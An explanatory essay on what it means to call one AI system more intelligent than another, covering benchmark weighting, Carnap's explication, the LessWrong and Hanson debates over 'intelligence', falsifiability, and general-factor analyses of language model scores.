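# What makes an AI system more intelligent? Reasoning, world models and optimisation as measures of capability

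## What does it mean to call one AI system better than another?

Measuring the capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means tying words such as "better", "smarter" or "more intelligent" to something observable. Most current discussion is about language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, described AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This works as a description of the research, but Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object that it doesn't say what intelligence is, and so can't be used to tell which of two machines has more of it.

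People also use the same words to claim that AI is approaching human intelligence, or that a system could build a more intelligent version of itself. Evidence can count for or against these claims only if "more intelligent" has a specific meaning.

### What the comparison leaves open

Whether model B counts as more intelligent than model A can depend on how much weight each kind of task gets. Suppose A gets 90% of translation tasks and 40% of programming tasks right, while B gets 70% of each. If the two kinds of task count equally, B scores 70% overall and A scores 65%. If translation makes up four-fifths of the work, A scores 80% and B still scores 70%. The ranking changes when translation's share passes 60%.

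Dhar and colleagues have a notation for this. Write f(M, t) for the expected success of model M at task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q for the task distribution, meaning the tasks over which somebody is making the claim and the weight that each one gets. The model's average success is then

E(M) = Σ Q(t) · f(M, t), summed over all the tasks t.

Anyone who calls B better on average has chosen a Q, usually without saying so. Equal averages can also mislead, because one model may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to look at how success declines as tasks get harder, as well as at the mean.

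The comparison also depends on the test conditions. A model may have ten seconds or ten hours, with or without a calculator or a search engine. It also runs inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test. If B had a search engine and A did not, the result is partly a comparison of harnesses. A claim that a system is "better than humans" depends heavily on whether the humans are average adults or specialists. The word "more" also leaves open whether the difference is tiny or very large.

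A system's performance is what it did on one occasion, while its capability is what it can do under stated conditions. A model that guesses blindly among four answers will be right a quarter of the time, so one success is weak evidence of capability. One failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, since the instructions may have been confusing or the software may have cut the model off before it finished. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck, but bad instructions will cause the same failure each time. The claim "B solves this kind of problem within an hour, with a web browser, in nine attempts out of ten" is much easier to check than "B can solve this kind of problem", because it states the conditions and the success rate.

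### Scores and what they stand for

Most comparisons between models rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People mostly care about the construct a benchmark is meant to measure, an unobserved property such as reasoning ability, rather than the tasks themselves. Because nobody can measure the construct directly, they use the score as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer, for example, is a very good proxy for temperature. Construct validity is the extent to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

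Proxies for intelligence are less reliable. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, with their rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. Dhar and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust intelligence benchmarks, but it seems to support only the weaker conclusion that the two scores are not both good proxies for the same construct. It doesn't show which score is at fault, if either is, because voters may be favouring a friendly tone or a tidy layout.

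They propose dropping the construct. Evaluators, they argue, should measure how widely and reliably a model succeeds, and need not assume that a hidden property called intelligence explains the success. They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who posits a hidden "athletic intelligence" fails, but only because the story is set up so that no such property could fit all three games. Whether one property does underlie success at many tasks is an empirical question that a thought experiment can't settle. The proposal also leaves someone to choose the tasks, but it has the advantage of keeping claims close to what evaluators observe.

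Another way to avoid arguing about hidden properties is to give an operational definition, which specifies a procedure for finding out whether, or how far, a word applies. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined measurable intelligence this way, as what the tests of intelligence test. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, considers whether this definition would work for AI. It has the advantage of being definite, since a machine can take an IQ test just as a person can. But it is narrow, because it implies that infants and people who can't read the questions have no intelligence. Boring knew this, and offered the definition as a starting point until further observation allowed scientists to extend it.

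One of Chen's examples shows why few people can rest content with the score alone. James Flynn found that IQ scores rose by something like 5 to 25 points per generation, and many scholars doubt that people became that much more intelligent. If intelligence just were the score, their doubt would be a contradiction in terms. It plainly isn't, so the word must mean something more to them than the number. (The definition also makes "higher scorers are more intelligent" true whatever happens, which is a poor quality in a claim that is supposed to report a discovery.)

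### Three kinds of concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed useful tools for this problem in the 1940s because he needed an exact concept of probability. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he sorted concepts into three kinds, using an example that Österblom describes in a doctoral thesis on Carnap's method. In the example, an early language has only "hot", "warm" and "cold". These are classificatory concepts, which put things into separate categories. Later, speakers acquire "warmer", a comparative concept, which relates two things and lets people put them in order. Later still, they acquire temperature, a quantitative concept, which assigns a number.

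Each step lets people express more. Two people who can't agree whether a room is warm may easily agree that it is warmer than the one next door. A good thermometer may show a difference of a tenth of a degree between two rooms that feel the same. Carnap thought quantitative concepts were the most powerful kind, mainly because scientists can use them to state general laws.

The same three steps apply to AI. Classifying a system as intelligent or not depends on where somebody draws the line. Judging whether it is more intelligent than the last model is a comparison and requires no line. Saying how much more intelligent it is requires a quantity. People often confuse these three judgements in public argument. A person can consistently hold that B is more intelligent than A, that neither is intelligent, and that nobody has a unit for the difference.

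Carnap counted IQ among the quantitative concepts. Österblom notes that in 1945 Carnap gave it as an example of a scientific replacement for "higher intelligence", just as temperature is a replacement for "warmer". But he did not think a number was enough. Chen quotes his remark that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoped to find laws connecting it with other quantities, found none, and dropped it. Temperature proved useful because it appears in many laws. An AI benchmark yields a number on the day it is released, but researchers have to find out afterwards whether that number is connected with anything else.

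### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Carnap called this procedure explication. It replaces an inexact concept already in use, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, for some purpose. The first step is to specify which use of the old word is meant. Someone who wants to explicate "salt" should say whether they mean table salt or the much wider class of compounds that chemists call salts. Carnap complained that philosophers habitually skip this step and ask "What is causality?" or "What is mind?" as if everybody already knew what they were asking about. The same complaint applies to anyone who asks "What is intelligence?" without saying which use of the word they mean.

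The second step is to propose the replacement. Carnap held that we should ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival. It makes no good sense to ask whether it is correct, he thought, because the old concept is vague. He gave four tests for judging how satisfactory a replacement is.

The first is similarity: people should be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Chen's counterexample is defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact but has nothing to do with intelligence. The second is exactness. Carnap did not fully explain this, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* reports that he sympathised with Arne Naess's account, on which one expression is more precise than another if it admits only some of the other's interpretations and no new ones. "Answers more of these 500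 questions correctly, in one hour, without tools" is one of many things that "is more intelligent" might mean, and it excludes most of the others.

The third test is fruitfulness, which for Carnap meant usefulness in stating many general truths. His example is fish. The everyday word once covered animals that live in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept covering only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. Carnap labelled this concept Piscis to avoid confusion. Animals in the narrower group have far more other properties in common, so more general statements are true of all of them. Carnap thought scientists were right to choose this concept over one that kept whales and stayed much closer to ordinary speech, because the gain in fruitfulness justified the loss of similarity. Simplicity, the fourth test, matters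 only when rival concepts do about equally well on the other three.

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round under its own gravity and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto lost its status as a result. Astronomers wanted a definition because they had discovered other objects rather like the known planets, but excluding Pluto was a decision about how to use the word "planet" rather than a discovery about Pluto. Some arguments over whether a given AI system is "really" intelligent seem similar, because both sides agree about what the system does and disagree only about whether to call it intelligent.

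The tests have weaknesses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Carnap never explained how to count general truths, which anyone can multiply by trivial rewording. In the best-known objection, Peter Strawson argued in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so their disappearance is no loss.

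Both men seem to have a point about AI. A researcher does nothing wrong by defining a measure of puzzle-solving, calling it intelligence and reporting only on that measure. But restating the result in ordinary speech as "AI is now more intelligent than people" is misleading, because readers will take "intelligent" in its usual sense when the evidence concerns only puzzle-solving.

A single replacement may also not be enough. Carnap examined the disputes over probability and concluded that the disputants were talking about two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. Chen recounts this episode with approval but then looks for a single universal definition of intelligence, which may be optimistic. Carnap's conclusion is a reason to at least check whether "intelligence" also covers several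 things that should be measured separately.

### Reasoning, world models and optimisation

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and, as Dhar and colleagues report, condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chen rates six definitions against Carnap's four tests: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, efficiency in learning and the ability to predict. Prediction, with an amendment, rates highest, but the ratings are one philosopher's judgement and another could weigh the tests differently.

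Three proxies for intelligence recur in most of the debate about AI. The first is general reasoning, the ability to draw sound conclusions and solve problems across many subjects. It is a candidate because it is close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence and to what most tests are designed to measure. The second is world modelling, which means using an internal representation to predict how an environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. The reason for including it is that a system that plans ahead has to anticipate what its plans will lead to. The third is optimisation, which means bringing about outcomes that rank high by some goal and would otherwise be improbable. It is included because it matches Legg and Hutter's summary and because an observer can in principle judge it from results alone.

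These measures could easily rank systems differently. Chen amended the predictive definition because a system might forecast accurately and gain nothing from its forecasts. Even two tests that both seem to measure reasoning agree only moderately. In a meta-analysis that Chen cites, people's IQ scores and their scores on complex problem-solving tasks correlated at 0.43, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In a simple linear fit, one score would therefore account for about 18% of the variation in the other, though measurement error in the tests probably hides some of the agreement. The meta-analysis also covered only people, whose minds are far more alike than a person's and a language model's.

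## When is a claim of greater intelligence trivially true or impossible to refute?

Some claims about intelligence are compatible with any test result. Sometimes the claim is trivial because it is true by definition, and whoever makes it needs a better definition. In other cases it is a real claim about the world, but its supporters make it irrefutable by having an explanation ready for every result that seems to contradict it. They need to say before the test which results would show that the claim is false.

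### Intelligence as whatever produces success

If intelligence is defined as whatever makes a system succeed, the claim that more intelligent systems succeed more often is true by definition and doesn't help predict which system will succeed. If A beats B at chess and then loses the rematch, this definition makes A more intelligent in the first game and B more intelligent in the second. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), where a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep.

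On the online forum LessWrong, a user called XiXiDu accused other members of using "intelligence" in the same way. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu recommends deleting the word from a sentence and checking whether the reader has lost any information. For example, the claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology becomes the claim that it will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, and a listener would expect exactly the same events. Replacing "intelligence" with "magic" doesn't change the predictions either. XiXiDu objects to using the word in place of a mechanism, but not to saying that a machine sorts a list by a particular algorithm, because anybody can examine the algorithm.

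The deletion test works on that sentence partly because the sentence already states the method. A commenter on the post suggested changing it so that the AI uses its intelligence to do something totally unforeseeable. Hardly any of the unforeseeable things a machine might do would end with it ruling the world, so without the word "intelligence" the listener no longer has a reason to expect that outcome. People often predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A weak chess player can't tell which moves Garry Kasparov will make, but can be very confident about who will win.

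The best-known reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain. He compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out that it won because it had a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. Saying that the American Civil War general Robert E. Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out superior numbers, better weapons and luck. Neither explanation describes the muscles or neurons involved, but explanations rarely go into that much detail.

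This seems right as far as it goes, though even the dormitive virtue rules something out, namely that the patient fell asleep because the bed was warm. "Fast" is a better explanation because people can time the cheetah on an empty track before the race. If the win were the only evidence of its speed, "it won because it was fast" would be nearly as empty as Molière's joke. Similarly, a historian who explains Lee's victories by his intelligence needs some evidence of that intelligence other than the victories.

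In *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, XiXiDu concedes that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but objects that the concept is too vague for anyone to estimate how large or how probable an AI's advantage would be. XiXiDu compares it to the scripts of *Star Trek*, whose writers put the word "tech" wherever the plot needed a solution and left science consultants to fill in the jargon later. One person replied that a vague claim can still have meaning. Telling someone who has lost their keys that the keys exist is useless, but the claim is meaningful because it would be informative to learn that it was false.

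Both sides have a point, and they are mostly discussing different claims. The claim that a more intelligent AI would have some advantage over us requires only that intelligence be one cause of success among others. Whether it would take over within weeks depends on how large that advantage would be, which we can't infer from the word "intelligent".

People also have a good reason to use the word "intelligence" before they can say how intelligence works. As another commenter on the original post put it, someone in pre-modern times could have explained what iron ore was only by describing how the rock looked and how to get iron out of it. That description didn't explain why the process worked, but people could use it to decide which rocks to collect. According to *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory* (2014), there is historical precedent for the mistake of confusing a definition given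 before there is a theory of something with one given afterwards.

### Hanson's "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the word "intelligence" is more misleading than that. His *The Betterness Explosion* (2011) starts with a parody in which someone discovers the basics of a grand unified theory of betterness. He uses it to become healthier, wealthier, more hardworking and better at developing the theory. After a few rounds he has a much better theory, and he can start a better business, win elections or raise a better army, until he rules the world. This sounds silly because "betterness" mostly describes what people want, and there is little reason to think that everything they want shares a common principle.

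Hanson criticises the idea that a machine could rapidly make itself more and more intelligent. He argues that people who worry about this use "intelligence" to mean roughly "betterness", or at least mental betterness. In his view, an intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, and intelligence is not a further capability. Making something broadly smarter therefore requires improving many of its capabilities, and there is generally no quick way to do that. He allows one exception, removing a handicap. For example, taking someone off a drug that has left them barely able to think will improve many of their abilities at once. He doesn't rule out a powerful theory of intelligence, but thinks we should want clearer signs of one before being very afraid of it.

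If "more intelligent" just means "better at mental tasks", then "more intelligent systems are better at mental tasks" is a tautology. Hanson thinks that improving many different capabilities together is hard. That is a claim about the world, so it could be false, and defining "intelligent" can't settle it.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected at the time that the comparison was a straw man. He argued that a theory of betterness is incoherent, because no single mechanism could make a better cup of tea, a better car and a better planet. But he thought it reasonable to think that some set of mechanisms supports many kinds of intelligent behaviour, and that an engineer who improved those mechanisms would improve all the behaviour together. His examples are a little unfair, since Hanson had limited his claim to mental betterness. Still, Loosemore identified the central question, which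 is whether different mental abilities share mechanisms. Hanson's own example of a drug that impairs many of these abilities suggests that they share some. Whether anyone can raise them all above their normal level as easily as a drug lowers them is still disputed.

In an interview with Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson also calls any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts", because it can do much more than any individual. He predicts that if an investor found some measure of how smart companies are and bought shares in the smartest, the fund would do no better than others, because investors have already put their money wherever the returns looked most promising. He may be wrong, and the prediction is about returns to shareholders rather than how well smart companies perform. Still, it shows how an independent measure can keep a claim from being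 trivial, because once someone has measured smartness separately from profit, "the smarter companies will make you more money" can turn out to be false.

### Concepts as bundles of correlations

Twelve years after Hanson's post, Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) gave a fuller defence of the word. Alexander was answering a complaint on Twitter that arguments about an "intelligence explosion" depend on Platonism, roughly the belief that intelligence is a pure essence that exists apart from intelligent things. He holds that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that the boxer would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, grip tests and so on. People don't list these separately because they will nearly all be true together. The question of whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger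 may have no answer, since one might box better and the other lift more, but that is no reason to give up the word.

Alexander's description can be tested because he says when the concept would fail. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights, people could fairly abandon "strength" as worthless. He applies the same standard to intelligence. Scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72 across people, close to the 0.76 he gives for the grip strength of a person's two hands. He also reports that Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. That is high for someone picked out only for playing chess, but lower than one might expect of the best player in the world, and Alexander thinks both reactions are reasonable.

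On this view, "B is more intelligent than A" is a prediction. Someone who has seen B beat A at algebra should expect B to do better at comprehension too, and that expectation could prove wrong. The evidence that the prediction holds is weaker for machines than for people. Alexander points out that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did better than its predecessors on both halves of the SAT. This is some evidence against Hanson's claim that broad improvement is hard to achieve, because OpenAI achieved it largely by using more computing power and training data, without having to work on each skill separately. Hanson could fairly answer that it took years and a great deal of money. A correlation among language models also wouldn't extend to every machine, since a pocket calculator beats everybody at arithmetic but can't read a sentence.

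In the earlier argument on LessWrong, Alexander had relied on a much bigger difference, the one between dogs and people. A dog would make a terrible general, chess player, mathematician and chef, and teaching it military theory wouldn't make it a better general. He expected the pattern to continue above the human level, so that a sufficiently intelligent machine would beat people at nearly everything for the same reason that people beat dogs. The commenter he was arguing with suspected that the advantage levels off. Draughts, for instance, is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and computers have found a strategy that never loses. A person who looked up the moves could therefore draw with any opponent, however intelligent. Perhaps other parts of life are like that, in which case extra intelligence would stop helping beyond some point. Observation could settle this disagreement, at least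 in part, so the word "intelligence" can't be empty as they use it.

### When every result fits

A meaningful claim can still be immune to evidence because of how people defend it. The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science around this problem, arguing that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some result that people could observe. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that the Sun would bend starlight by a definite amount. Astronomers tested this prediction during the eclipse of 1919, and their measurements could have contradicted it.

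Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second needed to prove he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought the ease with which the theory could explain every case was its main weakness, though Adler's followers saw it as a strength.

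Popper's criterion is hard to apply because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906, nobody tests a hypothesis alone. An astronomer who uses a theory of gravity to predict where a planet will be also assumes that the telescope works and that there are no other large bodies nearby. If the planet turns up in the wrong place, at least one of these is false, but the astronomer can't tell which by logic alone. W. V. O. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. The difficulty of testing a hypothesis alone is now called the Duhem–Quine problem.

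Adjusting an assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and Le Verrier later proposed another planet near the Sun to explain it. Nobody ever found that planet, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong. Both adjustments were respectable because each gave astronomers a place to look. Popper accepted a new assumption only if it made the whole theory easier to refute.

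The claim that an AI system B can solve a certain kind of problem predicts B's test results only if the instructions are clear, the software running the test works and the marking is correct. So when B fails, its defenders may blame the prompt, the written instruction the model received, and they may well be right. But they should then be able to write a better prompt and show that B succeeds with it. If fifty prompts fail and they still insist that the right one exists, they are treating their claim as impossible to refute.

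The better prompt also has to work on new problems. If someone tries ten prompts on the same four-way multiple-choice question, and each produces a fresh blind guess, the model has a 94% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰). An enthusiast who keeps only the successful prompt will conclude that the model could answer the question all along.

Sceptics have a matching excuse, that the model must have memorised the answers. This too is sometimes true, but it can be tested, because a model that has memorised a question should do worse when somebody rewords it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such a test on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. By a conservative rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated, which means roughly that they had probably appeared in the models' training data. Rewording lowered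 the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points. The fall was largest, at 19.8 points, in law and ethics, which were among the most contaminated areas. This pattern is better evidence of memorisation than the average fall alone, since rewording may simply make a question harder.

The same experiments show that a sceptic can attribute much more of a score to memorisation by changing how it is detected. A different method found signs of memorisation in 72.5% of the questions, over five times as many. The lower count is too small to explain why a model gets, say, 80% of the exam right, but the higher count might nearly be enough. A sceptic therefore needs to choose the method before seeing the score. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, also reacted unusually to rewording, which the paper attributes to a "distributed" kind of memorisation. That may be correct, but an explanation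 introduced for the one model that doesn't fit is an added assumption that needs its own test.

A sceptic can also accept the result and then raise the standard for "real" intelligence, which is the familiar complaint about moving goalposts.

### A general who wins four battles

Alexander's remark about Lee leaves open how anyone would know that a general was skilled rather than lucky. The person arguing with him on LessWrong offered a case simple enough to calculate. A general wins four battles in a row, each of which looked even beforehand, and concludes that he is a genius. A general with no special skill has a chance of 1/2 in each battle, so he would win all four with probability 1/16. Suppose for simplicity that a skilled general is certain to win. Let p be the probability of his being skilled before he has fought any battles. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability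 in the light of evidence, then gives

P(skilled, given four wins) = p / (p + (1 − p)/16).

If skill and luck were equally likely at the start, p is 1/2 and the answer is 16/17, or about 94%. Someone in the thread replied with nearly the same figure and asked what was missing. Much of what was missing was the starting probability. If only one general in a hundred has this kind of skill, p is 0.01 and the probability of skill after the same four victories is only 14%. He would need eleven straight wins to reach 95%.

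Assuming that skilled generals always win is also generous. If they win 80% of evenly matched battles, their chance of winning four in a row is about 41%. The probability that a general with four straight wins is skilled then drops to 87% if the prior probability was 50%, and to 6% if it was 1%.

A general's winning record is also weaker evidence of skill if we noticed him only because he won. If sixteen unskilled generals each fight four even battles, the chance that at least one wins all four is 64%, and that general is the one who will ask to be made president. The commenter compares this to investment companies that launch many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the survivors. The same selection occurs when somebody tries a model on dozens of problems and posts its most impressive answer.

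Suppose that the general's admirers have an excuse for every defeat, such as mud or a cowardly ally, so they would have called him skilled whatever happened. "The outcome was consistent with his being skilled" then has a probability of 1 whether or not he is skilled, so the formula returns the p they started with. This means that his victories can't support their belief either. The same is true for someone who defends an AI system by blaming every failure on the prompt.

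Even a very long run of victories wouldn't show that the general was intelligent in any broad sense, because he might be excellent at tactics and ordinary at everything else. Participants in the thread suggested finding out what other generals thought of his plans, whether he was good at chess and war games, and what grades he had earned at the military academy. These are ways to test for the rest of Alexander's bundle. They also suggested writing down detailed predictions in advance, because fulfilling those takes far more luck than telling a convincing story afterwards.

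### Letting the test define the word

*Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (Boring, 1923) defines measurable intelligence as what the tests test, which avoids all of these problems. "Anna is more intelligent than Ben" then means that Anna scores higher, so giving them both the test could refute it. The paper also supports its definition with evidence that people's scores differ widely, that they change little when people retake the same test, and that different intelligence tests put people in approximately the same order.

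But the claim then no longer shows what else Anna can do. Boring's essay gives an example from the First World War, when the American army tested its recruits and some competent surgeons scored low. Nobody doubted their value, but on his definition they were less intelligent, and the definition gives a patient no way to judge whether that matters. The army psychologists also found an average "mental age" of about fourteen, and alarmed readers said that America was a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring replied that this was true only of intelligence as the tests test it, and that adults presumably go on gaining skill and knowledge all their lives.

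The definition also makes the test difficult to criticise. When some people complained that the time limits were unfair to slow but accurate workers, Boring answered that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so a slow worker does have less of it. Someone who thinks the test mismeasures intelligence needs an idea of intelligence separate from the test, which the definition, taken strictly, doesn't allow.

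The journalist Walter Lippmann had attacked intelligence tests in a series of magazine articles shortly before. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagines a committee of sporting experts asked to devise a test, no more than an hour long, of the true athletic capacity of all men for their whole careers. The test might well give the same man the same score every time, but it could still be a poor guide to whether he will make a good swimmer. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), Lippmann adds that people are misled because the results are numbers. He argues that a foot rule measures a quality we know how to isolate, whether in soldiers or bricks, and denies that an intelligence test does the same.

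Boring wanted psychologists to extend the definition by checking how closely test scores correlate with any other ability they could measure. A modern defence, *Intelligence is what the intelligence test measures. Seriously* (2014), accepts more of the definition's consequences. If different mental abilities strengthen one another as they develop, their scores will be correlated even though no single thing called intelligence causes them. The total score is then just a weighted sum, chosen over other sums mainly for how well it predicts outcomes. Someone who takes this view can use Anna's score to predict that she will get a job done, but can't say she did it because she was intelligent, since a sum of scores doesn't cause anything.

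### One claim in four versions

The claim "B is more intelligent than A" can have all the faults described so far, but it can also be stated so that two people could bet on it.

| Version | Wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | B has more than A of whatever makes systems succeed. | Nothing. If A starts to win, A has more of it. |
| Unfalsifiable | B solves harder problems than A when people prompt it properly. | Nothing its supporters must accept, if they decide afterwards which prompts were proper. |
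| Too narrow | B got 430 of these 500 questions right on Tuesday, and A got 410. | A recount. But nothing follows about any other question. |
| Testable | On 200 new problems in each of five subjects, with the same tools and an hour per problem, B will lead A by at least 10 percentage points in at least four subjects. | A smaller lead, or none, in two or more subjects. |

The testable version requires several subjects because of Alexander's point about bundles, since a lead in mathematics alone would support only a claim about mathematics. It requires a 10-point margin because smaller gaps can easily arise by chance. If two equally good models each solve about half of 200 problems, their scores would differ by five or more percentage points in about a third of such tests, but by ten or more in only about one in twenty.

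Most of the work lies in settling the details before anyone sees a result. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends that people who describe a model's capabilities always specify its harness, its tools and its decoding policy, which is the rule for choosing each next word from the likely candidates. It also recommends varying the prompts, reporting which ones were in use, and checking whether an answer is a near copy of something in the training text. Together with the problems above, this gives a list of what the two sides should agree on beforehand:

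- the exact version of each system, with its harness, tools and decoding policy
- which subjects the problems come from, how much each subject counts, and who will write new problems after the developers have finished training both systems
- the time allowed, the number of attempts, and whether the best attempt or the average counts
- who writes the prompts, which practice problems they may use, and when they have to stop
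- who marks the answers, and how to remove faulty questions without knowing which system would benefit
- the size of the lead that would count as a win, and the number of problems needed to detect it
- which excuses either side may offer afterwards, and what further test would show whether the excuse is true
- which tasks outside the test the winner should also do better on, so that somebody can check

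## Do test scores reflect one general ability?

Alexander's defence of "intelligence" as a bundle of correlations works only if scores on different tests tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests is positively correlated, the positive manifold. They have since found it in many countries, and biologists have reported something similar in dogs, orangutans and mice.

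Spearman explained the correlations between test scores by a single general ability, which he called g. Nearly all psychologists accept that the correlations exist, but they still disagree about the cause, because several other things could produce them. The argument now extends to language models, which can be tested on thousands of questions.

### Extracting a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. To extract one, researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since scores may be percentages on one test and chess-style ratings on another. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns and put the results in a grid called the correlation matrix, R.

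Next they look for the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. This sum is the first principal component. Its weights w satisfy Rw = λw, with λ as large as possible, and λ is the variance of the sum. Each of the K tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is K, and the first component's share of it is λ/K.

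The calculation is simple when all the tests correlate equally, at some positive value r. No test then deserves more weight than another, the variance of the sum comes to 1 + (K − 1)r, and

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

| Correlation between every pair | 4 tests | 5 tests | 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.875 | 91% | 90% | 89% |

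A share of 44% is weaker evidence of a general factor than it may sound, because five tests reach it with a correlation of only 0.3, and five unrelated tests would give 20%. Comparing shares from studies that used different numbers of tests is therefore risky. Real correlations are also unequal, so putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the share, because the best weights do at least as well as equal weights.

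Factor analysis, a close relative of this method, treats each score as the test's loading multiplied by g, plus a remainder specific to that test. This model makes a stricter prediction than that scores will correlate positively. If g is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Splitting any four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations should therefore give the same answer however the tests are paired. Spearman used this check.

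### The evidence from language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) looked for Spearman's pattern in language models. The version published in 2024 covers 591 models from a public leaderboard and 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually between 0.45 and 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

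Part of this difference comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that luck has very little effect on a model's score over thousands of questions, whereas human scores vary with mood and tiredness, and this noise lowers correlations. The tests were also rather alike. All were in text, none tested spatial ability, and many questions came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, where luck affects scores more, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still well above the human figure.

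Their data don't fit a single factor, though, and Spearman's check shows why. Two of the tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, concern everyday language. In HellaSwag the model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, and in WinoGrande it fills a gap in a sentence. Two others are mathematical, one being GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the other a mixture of algebra and statistics questions. The two language tests correlate at 0.95 and the two mathematical tests at 0.80, which gives a product of 0.76. If each language test is instead paired with a mathematical one, the product of the two correlations is 0.42, whichever way the tests are paired. So tests of the same kind share something that they don't share with the others.

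Ilić and Gignac planned a model with four narrower abilities underneath the general one, but it gave impossible results (negative variances). Their final model had a general factor, one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between similar tests, which they added after looking at the data. A model adjusted this way needs new data to confirm it.

Later studies have also found a large first factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the newest data, a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that need software tools, so the collection is more varied than most. The first principal component still accounted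 for 79.4% of the variance across the 96 entries with complete scores. Some of these entries are the same model set to reason for different lengths of time, so there are fewer than 96 independent cases.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports the largest share, 90%, from 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. But he argues that the general factor is weakening. Without the science benchmark, its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. He links the fall to specialisation, and in particular to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

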